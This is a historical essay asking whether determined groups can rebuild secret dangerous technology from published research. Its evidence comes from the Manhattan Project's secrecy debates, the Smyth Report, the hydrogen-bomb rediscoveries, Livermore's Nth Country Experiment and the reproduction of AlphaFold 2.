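# Building Dangerous Technology in Secret from Published Research, and How Intelligence Agencies Judge the Risk

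## The question and its background

Since 1945 governments have tried to keep certain technologies from others by keeping the knowledge behind them secret. Specialists call the spread of a dangerous technology to more states or groups proliferation. Nonproliferation by secrecy means trying to prevent that spread by withholding knowledge, rather than by controlling materials, equipment or people. Critics hold that this policy cannot work because a determined group could use published research to build the technology in private. People have made that claim about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and, lately, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). All three grow out of dual-use technology, meaning knowledge or equipment that serves both civilian and harmful ends, so much of the science behind them is in the open literature: journals, patents, theses, official reports, the press and anything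 else the public may lawfully read.

### A secret or a head start

The argument began before the public knew that an atomic bomb existed. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, warned in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most. They pointed out that the fundamental facts were common knowledge, that Soviet physicists had understood them in 1940, and that in peacetime the project's staff would scatter to universities and continue closely related work. But they did see value in concealing whether a bomb would work, because rivals who had to proceed by guesswork would be more reluctant to join an arms race.

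Hiroshima removed that uncertainty by showing that a bomb could be made. Looking back in 1962 in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Henry DeWolf Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote the project's official history, called this fact "the great disclosure". He thought that any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could now eventually make a bomb, and that the only open question was when.

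President Harry Truman put the matter to his cabinet that September. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, said the country had nothing to give away, since "the secret will give itself away". Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson objected that the United States might hand over everything and receive nothing. The Attorney General wanted to keep carrying "a big stick". More members sided with Stimson than with Vinson, though some of them wanted six months to cool off first. Nonproarchive's *Pages 69-71 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023) summarises a memorandum in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised keeping the existing secrets for the time being.

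The two camps were closer on the facts than their quarrel suggests. One of the Joint Chiefs' reasons for keeping the secret was that other countries would need several years to develop the plants and techniques, which implies a temporary lead. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) estimated the Soviet delay at four to twenty years and argued that its length mattered less than whether the Soviets were cooperative partners by the end of it. Stimson also did not want to publish how to make the weapon. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson noted that the proposal did not include revealing the secret ordnance procedures to Russia or anyone else.

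Truman divided the knowledge into theory and practical know-how. In a message to Congress on 3 October, he called the essential theory "already widely known" and ruled out disclosing the manufacturing processes (Truman Library, 1945). Five days later he told reporters that the practical know-how was "our secret", then added that sharing it would do other countries no good because they lacked the industrial plant and the engineering ability (Truman Library, 1945). These two remarks are in tension. If nobody could use the know-how without the plant, then the lack of a plant provided most of the protection, and secrecy would start to matter only when someone else had built one.

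### The Smyth Report

By then the government had already decided what to disclose. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department released Smyth's technical history, soon known as the Smyth Report. The historian Wellerstein writes in *The Smyth Report* (2017) that he knows of no other case in which a concise history of a secret weapon came out within days of its first use. Truman personally approved the release despite British reluctance. In a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), Stimson judged a careful official statement "the lesser evil" because it would draw attention away from less careful speakers.

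The backers of the *Smyth Report* wanted it published for opposite reasons. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the science administrators who proposed it, thought citizens could not decide what to do about atomic energy without knowing the basics. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, wanted to limit what people disclosed. Some 500,000 people had worked on the bomb, and he feared many small leaks if none of them knew what they could discuss. Once the report was published, they could discuss what was in it, but the rest was still secret. Its foreword threatened anyone who went further with severe penalties under the Espionage Act (Groves and Smyth, 1945).

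Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman wrote the report's security rules, which were the first declassification rules for the bomb. By Wellerstein's account, a fact could be included if it was already known, if it was fairly obvious, or if it had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Tolman then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. Drawing on Smyth's letters to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that some subjects were cut more heavily than others. The report kept the nuclear physics but left out the ordnance work (the engineering of the weapon itself), the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves justified cutting the metallurgy and chemistry by saying that an average scientist could hardly do such work without supplies that were out of reach. The report spent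 two paragraphs on the plutonium works at Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources.

These choices led readers to overestimate the role of physics. The physics divisions made up only about 20 per cent of the staff at Los Alamos in August 1944, yet Smyth's book is mostly about physics and physicists. Wellerstein credits the historian Rebecca Press Schwartz with showing how far later histories inherited this slant. The editors released the ideas behind the bomb because they thought these would be of little use to a rival, and withheld the practical knowledge needed to build it. But a reader of Smyth could easily conclude that anyone who had the ideas was most of the way to a bomb.

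The physicist von Hippel says in a letter to a Princeton magazine, *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, that other countries found the Smyth Report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. The Soviet Union got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Smyth doubted that either the publications or the spying mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and knowing that a bomb could be built, but he conceded that nobody could measure how much each contributed. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, is therefore a poor test of what published research alone can do, because its builders also had a stolen design and the resources of a great industrial state.

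### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the claim that secrecy is futile runs as follows:

1. Outsiders can work out the key insight from the open literature.
2. The insight, together with ordinary competence, is enough to build the technology.
3. The builders can hide the work.
4. Therefore secrecy cannot prevent proliferation.

The key insight is the idea that a technology cannot work without and that, once known, sets the direction of all further work. For example, Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* recounts how the physicist Edward Teller pursued the hydrogen bomb for nearly a decade with unworkable ideas, until a suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in early 1951 led to a design that worked. Even the best-placed people can therefore miss an insight for years, although Teller, unlike anyone who came later, did not know that an answer existed. It would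 count against the first premise if capable people searched the whole of the open literature and found nothing, or found several candidate answers and had no way to tell which was right.

The second premise depends on what kind of knowledge building requires. People can pass on explicit knowledge in documents, but they gain tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement, only through practice and personal contact. If building requires mostly explicit knowledge, a good library and a competent staff may be enough. If it requires mostly tacit knowledge, a group could have the right idea and even the right blueprints and still fail. It would count against the premise if groups with enough money and material failed in this way, or if newcomers succeeded only after hiring people who had done the work before.

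The Manhattan Project only partly supports the third premise. Groves censored newspapers that even alluded to the secret factories and put off congressmen who asked where the money was going. Truman, though vice president, did not learn what the project was for until Roosevelt died. But Groves had the wartime powers of a government on its own soil, and Moscow still had spies inside the project. Signatures, the observable traces of a programme, would count against the premise if they came to light early enough for someone to act on them. Examples are a building, a power load, an odd purchase, or a group of scientists who stop publishing. Discovery after the programme has succeeded would not count against the premise, because the programme was hidden for practical purposes.

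The fourth line is a conclusion, and it is stronger than the three premises can support. Even if they are all true, secrecy might still delay a rival by several years, and whether that matters depends on what people do with the time. In 1962, Smyth thought that a delay of a few months, or even a year or two, no longer looked very important. A government that had used those years to negotiate controls might have disagreed. The conclusion would be false if withheld knowledge had stopped a group that had everything else it needed, or had delayed it for a very long time. The conclusion could also be true even if the first premise is false, because a secret that nobody can deduce may still be stolen.

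### Material and design

A nuclear weapons programme has two tasks, and the premises apply to them differently. One is to make fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a weapon needs. Enrichment separates a rare form of uranium from the common one. Reactors produce plutonium, which workers must then extract chemically from the used fuel. The other task is to design a device in which the fissile material explodes. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, in Atomic Archive's version, keeps the two tasks separate. Its chapter on Los Alamos treats the bomb itself as the last stage, after the production of the material.

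Designing a nuclear bomb costs far less than producing the plutonium for it. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which young physicists used open sources to design a bomb for an imaginary country. The design took about three person-years. The experiment's records, which the National Security Archive (2025) has published, include an estimate that the country would have spent about $60 million building the reactor and processing plants for the plutonium, and some $10 million a year running them with a staff of several hundred. The archive judges that access to fissile material remains the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

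A successful bomb design on paper is evidence about the first premise and part of the second. It does not show whether the designers could get the material for a bomb, and the plants that make that material are the hardest part of a programme to hide. Design and material are not separated in quite the same way in biology and AI, so a result about bomb design does not carry over to those fields without further argument.

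### States, companies and small groups

A determined group, meaning one that accepts high cost and risk to get the technology, may be a state, a company or a clandestine organisation. Smyth's confident forecast was about great industrial countries. A state can pay for plants, build them on land it controls and jail people who talk. A company can hire specialists and buy equipment as part of its normal business, which is good cover, but it cannot censor the press, and its staff can resign and take what they know elsewhere. Companies matter most in AI, where they build most of the advanced systems.

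A small clandestine group does the least that an observer could notice and has the fewest resources, so the third premise may well hold for it while the second fails. Robert Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, later thought that terrorists could build a nuclear weapon, provided they were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources", and few groups meet that condition. The secrets a government most wants to keep also depend on which group it fears. Wellerstein observes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, publishing the heavy, primitive designs of 1945 began to look more dangerous than publishing designs for the miniature hydrogen bombs that had worried officials in the 1990s, because a small group had no hope of making a miniature hydrogen bomb.

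### Restricted Data

The scientists who denied that there was a secret lost the argument in Congress. Time's *The Congress* reported that the senators drafting the atomic energy law agreed that the secret should be kept and argued mainly over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the 1954 version of the Act defines the category as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (the legal term that covers fissile material), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except information the government has declassified.

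Under ordinary classification, the government must own the information, or have some legal hold over its owner, before an official can mark it secret. Restricted Data, by contrast, is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it until the government releases it. According to a history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the government's power over Restricted Data extends to information that someone else owns. According to a separate FAS account, the government last used this power on privately generated work in 2001.

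The best-known test of the "born secret" clause came in 1979, when the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the journalist Howard Morland. Government lawyers argued that even a discovery made from public sources counted as a secret. They dropped the case after a college newspaper printed a different account of the same weapon, so the courts never made a final ruling on the clause.

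The law also makes the first premise harder to test. The Livermore physicists needed security clearances to work from public documents, because anything useful they wrote would be secret as soon as they wrote it. Decades later, Energy Department reviewers still withheld the list of open publications the physicists had read. The department's guide for spotting unmarked documents, FAS's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, gives the category a more modest aim than the one the four premises attack. It describes measures "to slow their spread".

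### What intelligence agencies do

Governments use their intelligence agencies to find out whether someone else is building such a technology. The agencies collect secret information through agents, intercepted messages and satellite pictures. They also read the open literature, sometimes to piece together a foreign secret from published work, and draw on reconstruction exercises, in which people without secret access try to recover a secret from open sources. The Livermore exercise was one of these, and two of its physicists briefed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) on the result. The agencies set out their judgements in written estimates. In the United States, the most formal kind is the national intelligence estimate, which gives the agreed judgement of all the agencies on a question.

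An exercise shows what a group could do with the sources it had, but intelligence analysts have to judge what a particular government or organisation is doing and intends to do, usually from fragmentary evidence. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts in the 1950s used the term "4th country" problem for the question of who would get nuclear weapons after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. After France tested a nuclear device in early 1960, they began to write of an "Nth country" instead, because they could no longer say how many more there would be.

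## How much of a secret can be worked out from outside

The number of possible "Nth countries" depended partly on how much a newcomer could find out without help from those who already knew. "The secret of the bomb" was really many discoveries, though people often speak of it as a single fact. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history of the first attempt to keep nuclear research quiet, lists nine of the discoveries behind the atomic bomb. Physicists had published five of them by March 1939 and kept the other four out of print.

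### Five layers

A technical secret has at least five layers. The first is feasibility, the fact that the thing is possible. The second is the approach, which is the broad route that works among the several a newcomer might try. The third is the mechanism, the idea that makes that route work, and it usually contains the key insight. The fourth is the exact values, such as quantities, dimensions and settings. The fifth is the craft of making the thing, which is largely tacit knowledge.

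Outsiders learn about each layer of a secret differently. A public success, such as Hiroshima, shows everyone at once that a technology is feasible. The approach tends to come out in pieces, through official histories and the visible properties of the product. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) reports that by 1965 French weapons designers had learned, from tips and from magazines such as *Aviation Week*, what fuel the American hydrogen bomb used and roughly how large, heavy and powerful the weapons at NATO bases were. Pierre Billaud, who ran the main French design laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, recalls that the information was "so sibylline that we did not know what to do with it".

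The French were missing the mechanism, which an owner can keep hidden long after the first public success. An outsider has to steal it, infer it from physical traces or think of it independently. Exact values are easier to recover because a well-equipped laboratory can measure or calculate many of them, but even a group that has stolen them needs time to check them. Reviewing a book by the historian David Holloway in The New York Review of Books (1995), the physicist Rudolf Peierls notes that Soviet designers still had to check everything in the description of the plutonium bomb that Fuchs had given them, because they could not be sure it was reliable. Outsiders acquire the craft mainly through people who have done the work.

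When experts say that everything is in the open literature, they usually mean the underlying science. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group of physicists who submitted a book on nuclear fission to a publisher in early 1946. They assured readers that any physicist, whether American, Russian or Chinese, could work out its contents from the Smyth Report and recent journals. They may well have been right about the physics, but practical know-how could not be worked out that way.

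### How physicists stopped publishing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, several years before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only within England, America and one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought the reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time, and scientific secrecy was alien to them.

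In January 1939 news reached New York that German chemists had achieved fission, splitting the uranium nucleus by bombarding it with neutrons. Szilard, who had moved to New York by then, approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about keeping fission work secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard later said that they had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the danger was real.

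A chain reaction needs each fission to release more than one new neutron, and teams at Columbia and in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot led the work, were trying to find out how many were released. By early April Szilard and his friends had brought in leading British physicists, Niels Bohr, a rival team in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Joliot's team refused to join the pact. According to Weart, the French doubted that everyone would honour it, feared losing both the credit and their funding, and expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American press release had also given the false impression that others had already announced their result.

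The French published their estimate on 22 April 1939. The figure was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and British and German scientists wrote to their governments about it. According to Weart, the paper prompted official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Readers learned about feasibility from a single number, so the layers cannot always be cleanly separated.

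Physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing their fission work when war broke out later that year, but American journals kept printing papers on the subject. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors, then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to settle the matter at Columbia, asked him to comply. German physicists later wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to a rare material that they never had enough of.

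Weart thinks that publishing the carbon value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Publication would probably have corrected the German error, but Germany's failure to build a bomb had other causes too. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway mentions that the research community was fragmented and that its leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, may not have been eager to build one.

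American journals finally stopped publishing fission research after a blunder. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which two Berkeley physicists reported the first step towards plutonium, without noticing that it had any bearing on fission. Szilard had only just persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper in which he predicted the remaining steps. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Within a few weeks he and his colleagues had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, without government involvement.

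### Reading the silence

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered a new form of fission. According to Peierls, Flyorov later noticed that no new papers on nuclear physics were appearing in American journals and rightly concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union start its own. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, repeats a third-hand claim that the lack of any American response to Flyorov's discovery also helped convince the Soviets.

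According to a wartime item in TIME, the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council publicly announced "voluntary censorship" of all scientific publications, and the *Physical Review* went from two issues a month to one. A general shortage of papers is harder to interpret than a gap in one subject, because physicists also stop publishing when they leave their usual research for other war work. Soviet nuclear physicists did so in 1941, and the German invasion kept at least one of their papers on chain reactions out of print. A foreign reader who reasoned about the Soviet journals as Flyorov did about the American ones would have inferred a secret bomb project that did not exist.

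Szilard had once drawn a similar conclusion from even less evidence. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram about Joliot's experiments being secret, and Szilard decided that Joliot must be working on fission. He was right, though the telegram may have been about something else.

Flyorov's letter may have had little effect. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Moscow also had much better evidence than a gap in the journals, because in October 1941 a spy had passed on a British government report that judged a bomb feasible. Soviet officials did nothing with the report, partly because the German army was advancing on Moscow and partly because Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation. After news of German work arrived by another route, Stalin ordered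 a project in September 1942. From the silence alone, Flyorov could tell that the Americans took the bomb seriously, but not whether they were right to or how they meant to build it.

Soviet physicists learned more from foreign papers. In February 1941, Maslov told the Soviet defence commissar in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* that recent papers, most of them published abroad, pointed to a chain reaction in uranium. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out how much uranium a bomb would need by building on a paper that Peierls, after some hesitation, had published openly in 1940. In Birmingham, Peierls and Otto Frisch started from the same paper and concluded that a bomb needed far less uranium than physicists had supposed, a conclusion that led Britain to take the bomb seriously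 and that German physicists never reached.

### The hydrogen bomb as a natural experiment

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of what outsiders can rediscover than the first Soviet atomic bomb, for which the Soviets had a stolen design. Teller and Ulam found the hydrogen bomb's key insight, the two-stage design, in early 1951. Five states had built a two-stage weapon by 1968. All five already had fission bombs (ordinary atomic bombs), and none had a published account of the two-stage mechanism to follow.

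The dates below come from Billaud and Journé, except the November 1955 date for the Soviet two-stage test, which comes from Wellerstein and Geist's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017).

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Years between the two | Years after the American two-stage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7.3 | – |
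| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 15 May 1957 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 |

Billaud and Journé end the Soviet interval with a device tested on 12 August 1953, the Sloika, which shortens it from 6.2 years to 4.0. The Sloika got about a fifth of its energy from fusion. A panel of American physicists chaired by Hans Bethe studied its fallout and concluded that it was not a two-stage weapon. Bethe later called it "a big boosted fission weapon", but the American weapons designer J. Carson Mark was happy to call it a hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and Geist point out that American officials had political reasons to play the Sloika down, since a lot depended on when the Soviets had caught up. Even so, the Sloika did not use the two-stage idea,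 so 1955 is the relevant date for judging whether outsiders found the key insight.

The intervals differ by a factor of three, and what each country knew at the start does not explain the differences. The United States had nobody to learn from and took 7.3 years. France took longer, even though its designers knew the weapon worked and had far better computers than the Americans had in the 1940s. China was the fastest of the five, and Bethe called its speed "a puzzle to which I have no solution".

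### Where the French years went

For most of the eight and a half years between its first fission test in 1960 and its first thermonuclear test, France was not trying to work out the thermonuclear design. The defence ministry refused to fund the research because it was worried about the cost and wanted simpler warheads first. President Charles de Gaulle then realised that China was about to overtake France, and in January 1966 he demanded a thermonuclear test by 1968. About fifteen months later, in April 1967, Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, wrote down the two-stage idea.

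This is close to the time the Americans needed. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and Teller and Ulam had their answer about a year later. The comparison is rough, since Teller had worked on the problem since 1942 and the French had thought about it on and off since 1955. Still, these dates give little sign that knowing an answer existed made the French any quicker.

Carayol's colleagues did little with the idea for five months. His note was short and explained almost nothing. Luc Dagens, who led the research on fusion, told Billaud that the idea must work and went back to his own two designs. Billaud admits he did not react well either. Early in September 1967, a meeting of some twenty scientists and engineers put Carayol's design on the list of tests for the following summer, along with both of Dagens's.

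Two weeks later the French air attaché in London brought a message from Sir William Cook, who had directed British thermonuclear research in the 1950s. The message was brief and contained no calculations. The deputy head of the weapons programme saw at once that it fitted Carayol's design, and the laboratory dropped the other two. Billaud is almost certain that the British government approved the approach, hoping de Gaulle would stop blocking Britain's entry to the Common Market.

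Billaud estimates that the hint saved one or two months, because preliminary calculations would have exposed the weakness of the other designs anyway. He is not a neutral witness, since he contributed an essential part of the winning design, lost his post at Limeil during the crisis, and disputes another scientist's claim to be the father of the French bomb. But his account of how the hint worked is convincing. He writes that without Carayol's note, the French would have had trouble understanding the hint and might have suspected a trick. A group with no ideas of its own would have got much less out of the hint.

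### Spies and fallout

France had little other outside help. Billaud regretted that France, unlike the other nuclear powers, had not developed the means to analyse fallout from foreign tests. It is harder to say how much the Soviet Union and Britain worked out alone.

Fuchs is the obvious suspect in the Soviet case because he attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946. In a secret 1952 memorandum, Bethe wrote that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong, and that any Soviet programme based on what Fuchs told them "must have led to the same failure". Teller disagreed, saying that the old and new ideas were closer than Bethe allowed and that Fuchs had worked on a line of research that later proved crucial.

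Bethe and Teller both had a stake in whether Fuchs had given the Soviets anything valuable. As Wellerstein and Geist explain, if he had, then J. Robert Oppenheimer and others who resisted Teller's early plans had squandered an American lead. If the information was worthless, Oppenheimer had been right to resist. Soviet documents released since then support Bethe's view that the spies' information on thermonuclear weapons was of limited value. Neither the 1953 device nor the 1955 one came from it.

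Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, accepted Bethe's view of Fuchs and asked how, in that case, the Soviets had developed a hydrogen bomb so quickly. Bethe thought the Americans had made the discovery through "a series of accidents", and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets had followed a similar course. Hirsch and Mathews suggested that the Americans had given the idea away by testing it. Fallout from the November 1952 test carried traces of the conditions inside the device, and competent physicists could have inferred the essential point from them. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that this was probably true but that he could not prove it. They concluded only that the information was there for the Soviets to find, and that nobody knew whether the Soviets had used it.

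The evidence on Britain is more direct. Bethe recalled that in 1960 the British told him they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had given them for a second opinion. This is one man's memory of a conversation nearly thirty years earlier, and the timing does not quite fit. Bethe thought the British needed about three years to build their bomb after getting the idea, but the table shows only eighteen months between the Soviet and British tests.

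Wellerstein and Geist, writing with access to Soviet records, argue that the Soviets found the two-stage idea independently. Soviet scientists had written down the two ideas behind their 1953 device by 1949, before there was any American thermonuclear debris to collect. The earliest known Soviet record of the two-stage idea is a January 1954 memo by Zeldovich and Andrei Sakharov, with a sketch that ties it closely to the Soviets' own earlier device. Even after building a two-stage weapon, Soviet scientists were unsure whether the American bombs worked on the same principle. If they had learned the principle from American fallout, they should have known that the bombs did. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Russian security services would surely have claimed credit for supplying the idea by now, if only to take it away from Sakharov, who became a dissident.

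Judging by the records, the Soviets probably discovered the idea independently. The records do not rule out some help from the fallout, because much of the Soviet history is still missing and the participants could not agree on who had thought of the idea. But Bethe's argument from coincidence is weak, because it assumes that the American path was the only one. Wellerstein and Geist conclude that there is no single path to a right idea, and the French case supports them. Ulam came to his idea while trying to make fission bombs more efficient, and the Soviets seem to have come to theirs from the limits of the Sloika. The French, at Limeil, started from an odd result in a computer calculation, which one of Carayol's colleagues had noticed and could not explain.

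### AlphaFold 2

In the history of the hydrogen bomb, the search for an idea is mixed up with politics, espionage and years of heavy engineering. A civilian case from AI involves much less of all three. At the end of 2020 the company DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, but did not yet publish the details. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing the system within seven months.

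The academics knew roughly what kind of model AlphaFold 2 was and that it went straight from data on related protein sequences to a predicted structure, but they did not know its specific architecture or training methods. They published their own system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day that DeepMind published its full paper. Epoch AI estimated from a chart that RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on the proteins from an international prediction contest, and AlphaFold 2 about 90 per cent.

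DeepMind had therefore revealed that the task was possible and most of the approach. The academics had to work out much of the mechanism and all of the exact values themselves, and the ten-point gap roughly measures what they had not found. Equipment was not a major obstacle, since they trained their system for four weeks on 64 graphics chips and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used about half as much computation as DeepMind had.

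Epoch AI suggests that such cases may reflect a "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories see that one has succeeded, realise that they can too, and put in more effort. It cites as another example the several companies that followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. The AlphaFold 2 case cannot show how strong this effect is on its own, because the academics learned that such a system was possible and roughly how it worked at almost the same time. They also had no need to hide their work.

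### What rediscovery times measure

A rediscovery time is an upper limit on how long secrecy delayed a particular rival, and the true delay may be far shorter. France worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb sixteen years after Teller and Ulam did, but it had searched hard for little more than one of those years. A fair measure would count from when the rival began searching in earnest, but for most programmes nobody outside knows that date. The last two columns of the table show how much the starting date matters. China was the fastest of the five counting from its own first fission test, but more than eleven years behind the Soviet Union counting from the American success.

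The table also includes only successes. A country that searched for the two-stage idea and gave up would have no test date, so the five discoveries do not show that everyone who looks will find the answer. The cases do show that capable people can work out a well-guarded mechanism without a published account of it. The French certainly did so before Cook's hint, and the Soviets probably did.

All five states had large weapons laboratories, working fission bombs and somewhere to test, which helped them both find the right idea and recognise it. In September 1967 the French had three candidate designs and planned to build and explode all of them if necessary. A clandestine group with the same three designs could not have chosen between them this way, so the time France took is no guide to how long such a group would need.

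## The Nth Country Experiment

Historians of the hydrogen bomb have to guess how much each team knew at the start and how much it learned from spies or fallout. The Livermore weapons laboratory in California tried to remove that guesswork for the ordinary atomic bomb. Between May 1964 and April 1967, three young physicists who knew almost nothing about nuclear weapons designed one for the laboratory. The organisers denied them access to secret information and made them record every source they used.

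### The rules

James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who had worked on the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, coordinated the technical side and edited the results. Frank explained in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) that Livermore asked only whether "a few capable physicists" without access to secrets could produce a credible design, and set aside the making of the nuclear material.

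A. J. Hudgins, the physicists' only contact at the laboratory, wrote the operating rules. He asked for a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield, or explosive force, but never gave a figure. His closest guidance was that a few such weapons should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

The physicists could use any unclassified source as long as they recorded it. They could also ask Livermore's staff for literature searches, calculations and experiments, provided they specified exactly what they wanted. The staff stood in for the imaginary country's laboratories. They were supposed to use only published techniques, and they gave the physicists the results of computer calculations but not the programs.

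Hudgins told the physicists to assume that any material could be made in any shape, so they never had to deal with manufacturing or buying parts, which were a large part of the real problem.

### Three beginners

David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in May 1964. Both had just finished doctorates and held one-year research posts, which Livermore later extended. Robert Selden, an Army officer with a new doctorate, joined them in March 1965. All three were in their late twenties. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn the physics of solids, and Selden liquid helium.

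Before the test, Dobson and Selden wrote down what they had known at the start. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had seen an exhibit that illustrated a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had taken one course from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos during the war and who spent part of an hour reminiscing about it. At his Livermore interview, Selden recalled all the nuclear physics he could. He found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew, and he didn't understand why until he arrived at Livermore.

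### Keeping out hints

The committee that supervised the work communicated with the physicists only in writing, to avoid giving away answers through what Dobson, Selden and Frank called "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (1969). It also answered only the questions the physicists asked. Frank compared the committee to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but does not mention that the tourist is heading the other way.

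The physicists worked inside the laboratory, among people who designed bombs, and they kept a list of possible leaks. When a colleague started to tell Dobson the most surprising thing he had learned about thermonuclear weapons, Dobson cut him off and left. Selden hurried out of his office when he heard someone next door sketching on a blackboard and talking about detonation. Both men speculated about an odd paperweight on a desk across the hall but never asked what it was. At a lecture for employees' families, the speaker said he would try not to say anything useful to any Nth country in the audience.

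Dobson pointed out that they would have ignored most of these remarks from people who knew nothing about weapons. The listed leaks look minor, although government reviewers have removed some entries. It was harder to prevent outside contact from giving the men confidence. After one episode outside the laboratory, which the reviewers have also removed, Selden felt he might make "a successful impostor as a bomb designer". Dobson said Selden's new confidence in their physics had encouraged him too.

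### Three person-years

Dobson and Pipkorn had agreed to work half-time, but Dobson worked only about quarter-time for the first year and a half. Selden worked full-time from his arrival. Pipkorn dropped out around the end of 1965, and in 1966 Selden continued full-time while Dobson worked half-time. In total, they spent about three person-years over two and a half years, not counting the time of the Livermore staff who answered their requests.

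Part of that time was spent on paperwork. The designers estimated that writing their main report took about half a person-year, while Frank later told audiences that reports and other documents had taken almost half of the whole effort. The designers warned against subtracting all of this time from the total, because writing had helped them understand the problem.

The designers later described their progress as three levels of understanding. The first was a grasp of the basic concepts, which the physicist William Davidon and two co-authors had already published in a 1960 report on the Nth country problem for the National Planning Association, a private research group. At the second level, the designers put numbers to the concepts, and by December 1965 they had a complete early design. They then began calculations that they expected to finish in "a month or two". The calculations took much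 of 1966 and led to a third level that they had not known existed. They wrote that they would have submitted a design from the second level if they had realised how long the work would take.

The designers delivered their full report on 14 December 1966 and changed their prediction of the yield in February. The test, on 10 April 1967, was done entirely on paper. Livermore's specialists calculated how the device would behave, using programs the designers had never had, and the laboratory's test group told the designers to assume that it had been fired. The committee then gave a small party, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", to celebrate "N = 6", since five countries had already tested a bomb.

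### The price of the rest

The three person-years of work produced a design but no hardware. In an appendix to the summary report, C. R. Henry of Livermore estimated what the imaginary country would need to turn the design into five to ten weapons a year. The weapons factory alone would have about ten buildings and a staff of about 400, who together would put in three person-years of labour in less than three days.

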